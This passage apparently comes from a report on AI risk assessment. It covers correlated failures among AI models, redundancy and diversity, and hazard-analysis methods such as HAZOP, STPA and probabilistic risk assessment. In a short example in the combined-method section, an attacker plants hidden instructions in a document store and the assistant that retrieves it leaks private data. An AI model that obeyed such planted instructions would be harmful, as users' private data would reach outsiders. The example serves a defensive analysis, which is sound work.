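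3. Adding the two gives the chance that both fail:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1−β)Q)²

The sum counts some cases twice, because both things can happen at once, but the difference is negligible when Q is small.

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both components fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. If all failures were independent, it would be 0.0001. The pair therefore fails almost 11 times as often as designers who assumed independence would expect, even though only a tenth of each component's failures are shared.

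Adding a third component lowers the total only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100, because the common cause still disables everything with probability 0.001. Halving β to 0.05 would lower the figure for two components to about 0.00059. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component, but engineers also use more complex models in which it may disable only some.

### Where β comes from

Nuclear engineers use records of past failures to estimate how often failures share a cause. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, and Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of common-cause failures at commercial power plants, in which staff classify each event. The laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* gives separate estimates for failures due to components, design, environment, people and other causes.

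Engineers can also score a design's defences, such as its diversity and the organisation's safety culture, and convert the scores into β. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) did this for a digital control system in a nuclear plant and obtained 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for software. With Q = 0.01 and the software figure, both copies fail with probability 0.0057, so the second copy prevents less than half of the failures. However, the scoring method was meant for hardware, and the researchers had to modify it for software.

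Estimating β is even harder for learned models. Developers may replace a model before anyone has recorded enough failures, and buyers often don't know what data the supplier used. A more basic problem is that β depends on the conditions of use.

For example, suppose the car's second detector has the same miss rates as the first (one person in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at night), and a tenth of crossings again happen at night. Even if the detectors fail independently within each condition, in a million crossings both will miss about 1 person by day (900,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000) and 40 at night (100,000 × 1/50 × 1/50). That total is almost five times the estimate of 8 that comes from multiplying the overall miss rate of 0.29% by itself, because darkness makes both detectors worse at once. β is about 0.011 for this mixture of crossings but 0 for a car that drives only at night, even though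 the pair is much more dangerous at night.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general formula based on Eckhardt and Lee's older model of software failures:

P(both fail) = E[b(X)] × E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X))

Here X is a situation, b(X) and t(X) are the two components' chances of failing in it, and E is an average over all situations. The covariance is positive when both components tend to be more likely to fail in the same situations. In the example, the first term is about 8 per million and the covariance is about 32 per million.

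Ghanem applies the formula to one model that writes code and another that looks for flaws in it. To measure their independence, he proposes dividing the rate at which the second model misses flaws in the first one's code by the rate at which it misses flaws in code from elsewhere. A ratio above 1 would indicate shared blind spots.

### Shared errors between AI models

The 2019 literature review *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* found no method for identifying common-cause failures in neural networks or defending against them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors among 349 language models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. The study compared pairs of models on questions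 both had answered wrongly, since accurate models naturally agree on right answers.

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%. Checking one model's answers against another's won't catch an error if both give the same wrong answer. These figures don't give β, which also depends on how often both models are wrong. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two models could choose the same one without having learned it from the same source.

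One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A buyer who chose these two suppliers for independence would have gained almost none on these questions.

The problem also occurs outside multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

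*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how little a crowd of models adds. On estimation questions, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. The usual formula for the number of independent answers that *n* correlated answers are worth is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 30 and r = 0.591, the result is about 1.65. Even with an unlimited number of answers, it would be only 1/0.591, or about 1.69. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges (models that grade other models' answers). Mistakes in the answer key could also make models seem to share errors, but removing the suspect questions from the estimation study changed the average error by only 5.3%.

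A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

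Researchers have found similar results in conventional software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities and found that their programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent.

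The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest circle that contains them is only about as wide as the distance between the two outermost points. The same mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal because the agents had misunderstood the geometry, which is the same in every language.

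### How much independence diversity buys

Combining programs can reduce failures even when their errors are not fully independent. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. A group fails only when at least two of its members fail, so voting removes errors made by only one program but not those that members share.

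Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured which differences help most. They used 12 models to write programs for 224 contest problems, then compared the gain from voting with the gain they would expect from independent failures. A score of 1 means that voting achieved the whole expected gain, and 0 means it achieved nothing. For groups of three programs, the scores were:

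| What varied | Same for all three | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, but still gave less than half the expected gain. The best combination of two models reached 0.59. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, so a team should test that model alone before paying for several. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, where a backup would be most useful.

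Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, while ignoring the grid's layout. Comparing only the test results would have made these programs seem more diverse than they were.

It is less clear whether using models from different families helps. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but the difference was only 2 to 7 percentage points after they adjusted for other characteristics. The study of estimation questions found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that errors were more correlated across families (0.60) than within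 them (0.48), but the families differed in size and ability. Among models of similar ability, the difference could easily have been chance.

Findings about better models also differ, though the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared wrong answers and found that more accurate models shared more errors. Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests the programs failed and found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Neither result justifies assuming that newer models will fail independently.

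*Different training data* should help when a gap in the data is the shared cause. In the detector example, suppose the team adds night images to one detector's training data, and that detector then misses only one person in 500 at night. Joint misses would fall from about 41 to 5 per million crossings, even if the other detector stayed the same. The studies of language models can't show how large this effect is in practice, because they compared finished models that differed in many ways. Ghanem also points out that models from different vendors may have learned from much of the same public text.

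One way to make paired programs differ more is to include programs written by people. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied pairs in which the system fails only if both programs fail. On one task, where each program had an average failure rate of one in 100,000, pairing two AI-written programs reduced failures 119-fold, pairing two human-written programs reduced them 212-fold, and pairing one of each reduced them 407-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been 100,000-fold. The corresponding beta factors were roughly 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.2%.

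At such low failure rates, a single remaining fault can dominate these figures. On another task, the programs in some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the AI-written programs were less likely to fail where the human-written ones did. But the human programmers wrote their programs before AI assistants were common. A company that hires people to write a backup today may get code written by the same models it was trying to avoid.

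The remaining option is a check that is not learned. Ghanem argues that conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, though he has not measured this. In the car example, a simple radar that brakes for obstacles would not depend on night photographs. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends that redundant learned components differ in design or use different kinds of input. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that using different kinds of sensor reduces common influences without eliminating them. For instance, the radar and the camera may use the same brakes, and a mistake in the specification can mislead the designers of both.

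### Many decision-makers and one model

Separate organisations can also share a cause. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each employer picked one of 20 models at random, the figure was about 20%. If all the employers used one model and the same job description, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but an unfairly rejected applicant would gain little by applying elsewhere.

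An audit of one employer would show an ordinary rejection rate. Kim and colleagues note that New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms use the same algorithm.

Sharing a model also helped some applicants. In a second simulation, each employer could hire one person, and each person could accept one job. When all the employers used the same model, the people who found jobs were more likely to get an employer they preferred, because they had more offers to choose from. Employers did worse, since they hired fewer of the applicants whom human reviewers had rated highest. Employers did best with the latest model from each company, which suggests that greater accuracy can outweigh some loss of diversity. The human ratings covered only 30 applicants and 15 jobs, so this is limited evidence about real labour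 markets.

### Acting on a cause across a sector

Shared causes also make failures more likely to happen at the same time. Suppose 100 hospitals use X-ray programs that each have a 1% chance of failing on any day. On average, one program fails per day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, ten or more hospitals will almost never lose their programs on the same day. If they all come from one shared base model, every hospital loses its program on one day in 100, and none can take over another's patients. Each hospital sees the same failure rate in both cases, so only someone who compares failures across hospitals can notice the difference.

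A regulator in that position has good reason to act on the cause. If the base model learned from too few images from one make of scanner, the model's supplier can correct it once. Otherwise, 100 hospitals would each have to discover the problem and work around it. NASA similarly argues that work on recurring software weaknesses can make several of its spacecraft safer at once. The supplier would have to test the correction carefully, because a faulty update would also reach every hospital.

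Requiring hospitals to use different models would make simultaneous failures less likely, but it could force some hospitals to use a less accurate model, and different models might share errors anyway. The regulator would first need to know which products share a base model, data source or supplier. If incident reports name only the hospital and the product, failures of the same model may look unrelated.

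## Cause lists compared with scenario and system analysis

A cause list can show that 100 hospitals depend on the same base model, but not what will happen on a particular hospital's wards when that model fails. To work that out, safety engineers use methods that start from an imagined situation, an unwanted event, a function or a decision instead of a known cause. Supporters of these methods argue that a list of separate causes will miss much of the harm, because harm depends on how people use a system and how its parts interact. Few researchers have tested this claim on AI systems, and both sides rely mostly on arguments and worked examples.

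### Four other procedures

In *scenario analysis*, a team works forward from a situation to its consequences. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from older industries for companies that want to build AI as capable as people at most mental work. In a common version of scenario analysis, the team picks a few *driving forces*, the events or trends that will most shape the future, and combines them. In an example about competition in the energy industry, the forces are the supply of natural gas (favourable or unfavourable) and the government's approach (interventionist or hands-off), which together give four scenarios. The team writes a story for each scenario and then discusses its risks.

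The same technique works for a single product. For the pedestrian detector, the forces might be how much driving happens at night and how closely drivers watch the road. The most dangerous of the four scenarios combines night driving, when the detector misses more people, with inattentive drivers. But the technique includes no guidance on choosing the forces, as Koessler and Schuett point out, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

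The *fishbone method* works in the opposite direction. The team writes an unwanted event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws categories of cause, such as equipment, people and environment, as the bones. Within each category, the team keeps asking how the problem might occur. In an aviation example, the event is a failed tyre. One cause under equipment is mismatched tyres, which result from someone replacing an old tyre with a newer version. The method is quick, but a team that forgets a category will miss the causes in it, and the diagram can't show feedback loops.

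*Hazard and operability analysis*, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry. A group of experts divides the system into functions, called nodes, and combines each one with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Each combination suggests a way the function could depart from its design. The experts then record the hazard, its causes and possible controls.

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted HAZOP for systems with learned components. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. Under the guide word "no", they consider what happens if the vehicle takes no action: the current could push it into an unsafe area. One cause is a missing camera signal, and one control is a second guidance system that uses sound.

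Qi and colleagues carry out the analysis at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned model, and the layers inside the model. Some guide words need new meanings. "Less", for example, refers to too little data instead of too little liquid. Others are new, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. At the development level, combining "wrong" with the labelling function gives wrong labels, which are also on Schnitzer and colleagues' list. HAZOP can therefore produce something like a cause list for one project. The analysis ends once every combination of node and guide word has been considered. The vehicle has 11 nodes, so eight guide words would give 88 combinations, or more if some nodes have several properties that could go wrong.

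*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to three AI systems. One was a model under development in the Netherlands to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. With invented details, the steps for such a system might go like this:

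1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a baby's death, and the hazard is that a baby with sepsis goes untreated. The analysts also mark the boundary of what they can change, which might include the hospital's software but not the design of its laboratory equipment.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The doctor controls the baby's treatment, and the model's score is part of the feedback the doctor receives.
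3. They look for *unsafe control actions*, which include failing to act and acting at the wrong time. Here the doctor does not order antibiotics for a baby who has sepsis.
4. They work out how this could happen and write a safety requirement to prevent it. The doctor might mistake an old score for a current one, so every score must show the time of the measurements behind it.

The five methods have different gaps:

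| Method | Starting point | What the team works out | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause list | a known cause | whether the cause applies to this system | unrecorded causes and combinations of causes |
| Scenario analysis | an imagined situation | what could follow | situations nobody imagined |
| Fishbone | an unwanted event | what could have led to it | forgotten categories and feedback loops |
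| HAZOP | a function and a guide word | how the function could depart from its design | harm from functions that work as designed |
| STPA | a decision or command | when it would be unsafe | people, software or feedback missing from the diagram |

HAZOP has this gap because it assumes that problems arise only when something departs from the design. The video service that keeps teenagers scrolling would pass a HAZOP review because it works as designed. STPA defines a loss as harm to anything the affected people value, so the analysts could count the teenagers' lost sleep from the start.

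### The case for scenarios

CASMI's *AI Safety* describes a workshop on scenarios that brought together practitioners in medicine, journalism and law. An earlier workshop held by CASMI, a Northwestern University centre, had proposed a list of harms. The organisers of the scenario workshop complained that people discuss AI in terms of abstractions, such as fairness, transparency and bias, that are almost impossible to put into practice. They also objected to testing AI without considering how people use it. Cars, for example, remind us to fasten our seatbelts because we tend to "forget" inconvenient things, and the organisers doubted that anyone could understand AI's effects while ignoring such tendencies.

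Participants worked in groups with technologists and wrote short stories about their own fields. Each story had a time and place, characters with motives, and a chain of events leading to some effect of AI. In one, Bill Howard visits a crowded clinic about a dark spot on his skin. A model classifies the spot as a benign mole, and an exhausted doctor immediately agrees. But the model's training images all came from a different kind of machine, and it classifies every image from this clinic's machine as benign. Months later, a dermatologist recognises the spot as skin cancer.

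Two common entries on cause lists, unrepresentative data and over-reliance, cover most of what goes wrong here. The scenario adds the crowded waiting room, which explains why the doctor didn't look more closely. A clinic that counts on doctors to catch the model's mistakes would learn from the scenario that they are least likely to do so on busy days.

Another story would be harder to predict from a list. An elderly woman uses a medical app because her insurer charges extra for in-person appointments. She develops a terrible cough, and the app's model replies that the cough is beyond its expertise. She then asks a general chatbot, which suggests that she is gravely ill. Her doctor, wary of chatbot diagnoses, tells her to rest and check back in two weeks, and she gets worse.

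The app's model declined to answer when a question was beyond its ability, as many safety engineers would want. An auditor using a cause list might well have recorded this as a working control. The harm came from the price of an appointment and the doctor's irritation with chatbots, neither of which is a general feature of AI practice.

CASMI reports that participants found problems that outsiders might have missed. It calls the workshop a proof of concept and did not aim for complete coverage. No second group worked from a list, so the workshop can't show how many of these problems a list would have missed. There is also little evidence that the scenarios organisations develop actually occur, according to Koessler and Schuett.

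They do cite a 30-year forecasting exercise about the US mental health profession, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. However, the organisers supplied the scenarios, so the exercise tested whether experts could judge a given scenario, which is easier than thinking of the right one.

### The case for analysing the whole system

Rismani and colleagues object to examining the data, the model and the users separately. A component can pass its own test and still contribute to harm when combined with others. For example, a classifier can meet a formal standard of fairness and still contribute to harm if developers train it on a harmful data set. People working on different parts of the system may also each notice a problem and reasonably consider it minor, even though the problems are serious when combined.

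Suppose a baby with sepsis needs antibiotics within six hours of the first abnormal measurement. Nurses have up to four hours to enter measurements, the software recalculates its scores every two hours, and doctors check the scores every three hours. Even if everyone meets their target, the warning can take nine hours to reach a doctor. Someone with a cause list might check for late data, find a delay of four hours and accept it because it is shorter than six. An analyst using STPA would have all three delays in one diagram and could add them up.

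Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, propose studying the properties that make a system prone to accidents instead of looking for a root cause. They draw on Charles Perrow's *normal accident theory* (1984), according to which accidents are unavoidable in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling, where trouble in one part quickly affects others. During such an accident, the operators can't understand what is happening, even though each component may be simple.

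One example, called bursting, troubled engineers in the 1970s and 1980s. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its model of the machine it controls. While the machine runs steadily, its signals vary too little for the controller to estimate the model correctly, and the estimates drift until the system starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies more varied signals, the controller corrects its estimates, and the system becomes stable again. An engineer who inspected it afterwards might find nothing wrong with the machine or the controller.

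Nobody would have predicted bursting from a list of faulty parts. But once engineers understood it, they could add "too little variation in the input" to a list of causes, and designers of other adaptive controllers could check for it. System analysis and cause lists can therefore complement each other, because an interaction that one team discovers can become an entry on the next team's list.

Adding controls can also make a system harder to operate. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how conflicting readings from two pressure gauges confused operators during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A team that adds a monitor for every cause on its list could end up with a system that nobody understands in an emergency. Staff also change a system as they gradually depart from written procedures to save time. This may do no harm until an emergency requires them to coordinate closely again.

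The weakness of this approach is that an engineer can't work out what to repair from a property such as tight coupling. The theory also doesn't specify when the unavoidable accident will happen. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge the objection that, for some systems, the accident may take far longer to happen than anyone intends to operate them.

### What cause lists do better

An entry on unrepresentative data is useful to anyone who trains a model, while a story about one clinic mostly helps people who work in similar clinics. Reusing a list can also save time. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends 1,000 hours compiling a list and 10 hours checking each product against it, while scenario workshops take 60 hours per product. The list saves 50 hours per product, which makes up for the time spent compiling it after 20 products, or sooner if several companies share the work. Compiling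 a good list is slow, and Koessler and Schuett note that a taxonomy of risks from language models, by researchers at Google DeepMind, had 23 authors.

A list can also include causes that a scenario writer would be unlikely to imagine. A dermatologist could easily think of an exhausted colleague, but probably not of a difference between the light sensors in two imaging machines. CASMI put technologists in the groups, which helps, though they can overlook causes too. Leakage of test data into training is especially hard to imagine because it gives the model an excellent score and causes no dramatic event to write about.

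Koessler and Schuett list avoiding blind spots among the main benefits of risk taxonomies, which are organised lists of risks or their sources. They recommend taxonomies "strongly", one step above scenario analysis and the fishbone method and two steps above STPA. These ratings are based on their judgement of what suits companies worried about catastrophes, not on a count of the hazards each technique finds. They add that taxonomies improve the other techniques, for example by supplying driving forces for scenarios and categories for a fishbone diagram.

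Some advocates of scenarios also use past failures. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, the centre's director, Kristian Hammond, responds to companies that excuse themselves by saying they can't anticipate everything. He suggests that they look up past incidents with similar products, vary their assumptions about their own product, and ask future users to write scenarios.

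A company might vary an assumption by imagining that a social network earned its money from subscriptions. The network would no longer need to keep people on the site, so the company can identify the business model as a source of addiction. Hammond's advice to look up past incidents is close to using a cause list, and he concedes that a very new product may have no useful precedents. He also accepts that all three approaches together won't find everything.

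### Counting the interactions

The most serious objection to cause lists is that causes can interact, while a team normally checks the entries one at a time. The 24 entries on the list of Schnitzer and colleagues form 276 pairs and 2,024 triples. At ten minutes each, the pairs would take 46 hours to check and the triples another 337. There are almost 17 million combinations of all sizes. The cause list was supposed to spare the team from working through an endless list of scenarios, but checking its combinations creates a similar problem.

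A team can reduce the number of combinations by considering only the causes that matter for its system. If eight causes remain, there are 28 pairs and 56 triples, and the team could discuss all of them in about 14 hours. However, this filter can remove a cause that looks harmless alone but may be dangerous in combination, such as a small delay in the data that adds to two other small delays. Removing causes that can't occur in the system is safer than removing those whose effects seem minor.

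Koessler and Schuett suggest a less exhaustive technique called *causal mapping*. A group writes down events, puts similar ones together and draws an arrow wherever one event influences another. The group then looks for feedback loops and for events with many arrows. In the grid detector example, the map might have an arrow from a lower alarm threshold to more false alarms, and another from false alarms to engineers ignoring the detector. The group doesn't have to rate every pair, but it will miss any connection that nobody thinks to draw.

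Even a complete table of pairs would cover only interactions between listed causes, so it would omit the elderly woman's insurer. A pair of causes also does not specify the order of events or the time between them, which can determine whether anyone gets hurt. A control diagram is therefore a better tool than a longer list for a system in which timing matters, such as the sepsis model.

### Direct comparisons of the methods

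Cause lists can be tested against other methods by applying them to the same system and comparing the hazards they find, but such studies are rare for AI. Sun, Li and Zio (2022) compared HAZOP, STPA and two other methods on automatic emergency brakes for cars, but none of the four was a list of AI causes. Qi and colleagues cite this comparison to support their view that HAZOP is easier to carry out than STPA and clearer to communicate. Ease matters because a team under pressure may abandon a difficult method halfway through, but an easier method doesn't necessarily find more hazards.

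Researchers who work on AI have mostly tried one method at a time. Besides the sepsis model, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a reinforcement learning system and a text-to-image program. They concluded that the method needed only a few changes and wrote a guide for people with no training in system safety, clarifying the wording after four people tried an early draft. Qi and colleagues aimed to cover every potential hazard, but they tried their method on one vehicle and had no independent count of its hazards for comparison. These studies are good evidence that researchers can use the methods on AI systems, but they don't show that the extra work finds hazards a cause list would miss.

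A more informative study would measure how many hazards both methods find. Suppose a team with a cause list finds 30 hazards in a system and a team using STPA finds 24. If 20 of the hazards are the same, STPA has added only 4, but if 6 are the same, it has added 18, and a company would have good reason to pay for both methods. Comparing only the totals would miss this difference. The researchers would also have to compare how serious the extra hazards were, and give each method to several teams so that one unusually good analyst didn't decide the result.

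### A combined method

Since the methods have different gaps, Koessler and Schuett advise companies not to rely on a single one. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) combines a structured list with reasoning in both directions. Probabilistic risk assessment is an established way to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents from the sequences of events that could produce them. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. The AI version is for general-purpose systems, which may fail in unprecedented ways.

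The structured list has five levels. The top level has four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its *affordances* (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life where harm occurs. The second and third levels subdivide these categories. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, a web page from the same project, shows six areas of harm each for individuals, society and the biosphere. The fourth level groups related hazards, and the fifth lists individual hazards.

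Wisakanto and colleagues aim for comprehensive coverage only at the upper three levels. They call their individual hazards "illustrative rather than comprehensive" and expect assessors to add others from incident databases, specialist catalogues and discussions with experts. Coverage is easier at the upper levels because the headings are broad. For example, the heading for psychological harm to individuals covers a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions, whether or not anyone has thought of that hazard. The heading prompts assessors to look for hazards of this kind, but they may still miss this one.

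To look more systematically, the assessor takes one item at a time, such as the system's knowledge of biology, and imagines it at the highest level plausible for this system. The assessor keeps everything else fixed and considers what harm becomes possible. The assessor also separates harm caused by incompetence, when the system fails at something people want, from harm caused by competence, when it succeeds at something they don't want. The video service that would pass a HAZOP is an example of the second kind.

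Next, the assessor traces how each hazard could lead to harm. For example, an assistant might answer questions by looking them up in a store of documents. Working forward, the assessor starts from the assistant's ability to add outside documents to the store. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it while answering an ordinary question and sends private data to an outsider. Working backward from the leak, the assessor could notice that the assistant needed permission to send data out. Removing that permission would also stop leaks that begin in other ways.

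The combined method reduces the interaction problem but doesn't solve it. Assessors examine pairs of items, such as a field of knowledge and a kind of access. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats, because there are too many combinations to check each one. The web page lists five fields of high-risk knowledge, six affordances and 18 areas of harm, which give 540 combinations before the assessor considers any of the system's capabilities.

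Finally, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. Suppose an accident has a yearly probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and would kill between 10 and 100 people. The expected deaths per year are then between 0.01 and 1, so the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this imprecision because they prefer rough answers about the whole range of risks to exact answers about a few. They also require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions, so that a critic can challenge a particular step instead of the final number.

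### Which method to use first

Koessler and Schuett say that no technique is tied to a specific situation, so the order in which a team uses them is a matter of judgement. For a familiar product, such as an X-ray program much like those hospitals already use, a cause list is the best place to start because other teams have already found many of the ways such programs fail, and tests exist for most of them. The team can then concentrate on what is different about this hospital, perhaps with an STPA diagram of who reads the results and how quickly.

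A novel product has few past failures to learn from, so its developers should start with scenarios written jointly by people who know the field and people who know the technology. They should then go through a cause list too, since even a very new product usually depends on ordinary training data. A familiar model also counts as novel in an unfamiliar setting. The skin model, for example, might have worked well for years in the clinics whose machines supplied its training images, but it would still be novel in a clinic with different machines.

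The developer of a general-purpose model can't describe most of the settings in which people will use it. A broad structure like that of Wisakanto and colleagues is a better starting point for the developer, because it draws attention to abilities and areas of harm that a team might otherwise ignore. The developer can then write detailed scenarios for the most worrying combinations. A company that builds a product on the model, however, knows what the product is for. A retailer whose assistant answers questions about deliveries can consider harm to the biosphere only briefly and return to an ordinary cause list, starting with what the assistant has permission to do.

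## Testing how much a list covers

A retailer that relies on a list of common causes assumes that the list contains most of the causes that matter for its AI assistant. The list's compilers could support that assumption by showing that past incidents fit the list, that people who use it notice hazards before anyone gets hurt, or that projects with the list do less harm than projects without it. These claims are separate, so a list that passes a test of one can fail a test of another.

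### Classification, prediction and harm reduction

*Classification* is the easiest claim to test. Researchers take a random sample of incidents that the compilers didn't use, ask at least two people to match each incident to an entry, and calculate the share that fit. A high share means little if the entries are as broad as "careless engineering", which would fit almost every incident.

To test prediction, researchers need a list that predates the incidents and a team that doesn't know what happened. The team applies the list to systems before release and writes down the hazards it expects, and the researchers later compare these with what went wrong. They also have to count false alarms. Suppose 10 of 50 new systems go on to cause harm. A team that flags all 50 catches every harmful system but doesn't help developers tell which ones are dangerous. If the team instead flags 15, including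 8 of the harmful ones, it misses two but gives developers a much smaller group to check.

*Harm reduction* is harder to show, because a team may predict a hazard but lack the money or authority to address it. The best test would randomly assign projects to use the list or not, then compare the harm caused by the two groups. Such a trial would have to be large. For example, if 10% of projects cause a harmful incident within a year and the list would lower this to 7.5%, researchers would need about 2,000 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

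Most of the evidence is about classification. The power grid exercise by Schnitzer and colleagues consisted of interviews, so it did not test prediction or harm reduction.

### Estimating what is missing

Two statistical methods can roughly estimate how many causes a list lacks. One is *capture–recapture*, which ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

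The same reasoning works for two teams that look for causes in the same system. Suppose one team finds 18 causes and the other finds 15, with 12 in common, so they have found 21 between them. The second team found 12 of the first team's 18 causes, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the causes there are, then its 15 causes are two thirds of the total, which must be 22.5. In general:

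estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of causes each team found, and m is the number both found. The estimate suggests one or two causes are still missing, though with numbers this small, chance alone could easily put the total at 25.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every cause is equally easy to find. But teams with the same training tend to find the same causes and overlook the same ones. Suppose a system has 40 causes, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious cause and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 18 causes, 13 of which the other team also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 25, which is about 15 too low.

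Teams with very different training can cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If a team of nurses and a team of programmers had only 6 causes in common, the formula would give 45, perhaps because each team looked in places the other ignored. The result also depends on what counts as the same cause. If the teams in the first example decided that two of their 12 shared causes were different, the estimate would rise from 22.5 to 27. Since most teams that work on AI have read the same papers, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

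*Good–Turing estimation* uses incidents instead of teams. Suppose researchers find the main cause of each of 100 incidents, and 8 causes appear only once. The chance that the next incident has a new main cause is about 8/100, or 8%.

To see why, imagine removing one incident from the 100 and checking whether its cause appears among the other 99. The cause will be missing only if it appeared once, which is true for 8 of the incidents. Treating each incident in turn as the next one would therefore produce a new cause 8 times in 100. At this rate, the chance of at least one new cause in the next ten incidents is 57% (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

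The method estimates how often new causes will turn up, not how many there are. The 8% might consist of 8 causes that each account for 1% of incidents, or 80 that each account for 0.1%. The method also gives every incident equal weight, although one of the rare causes might be the one that kills people. And it assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. An estimate based on incidents in 2019 would not have accounted for prompt injection, because few people were then using language models that could act on what they read.

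### What incident records show

Researchers who want to test a list on real cases often use the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used it to study how AI leads to harm in practice. The database had more than 1,200 incidents by then. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms:

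- *Harm by design*: the developer builds the system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nude images of real people.
- *Misuse*: a user turns a system to a harmful purpose that its developer didn't intend.
- *Attacks*: someone interferes with the system itself.
- *AI failures*: the system makes errors, breaks down, gets worse over time or produces biased results.
- *Failures of human oversight*: a person who should catch the system's mistakes doesn't.
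- *Integration harm*: a system that works as intended does harm because of where people have put it.

Hoffmann developed the mechanisms from a close study of more than 200 incidents, not chosen at random. To check the mechanisms, she sorted a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of these, or about 44%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. An incident could have several mechanisms. For example, both the software and the people checking it failed when a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English test for immigrants to the UK. The software marked 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but they did so for more than half of the marked tests.

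In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. This seriously limits any attempt to match incidents to causes, since news reports usually contain even less information about the training data.

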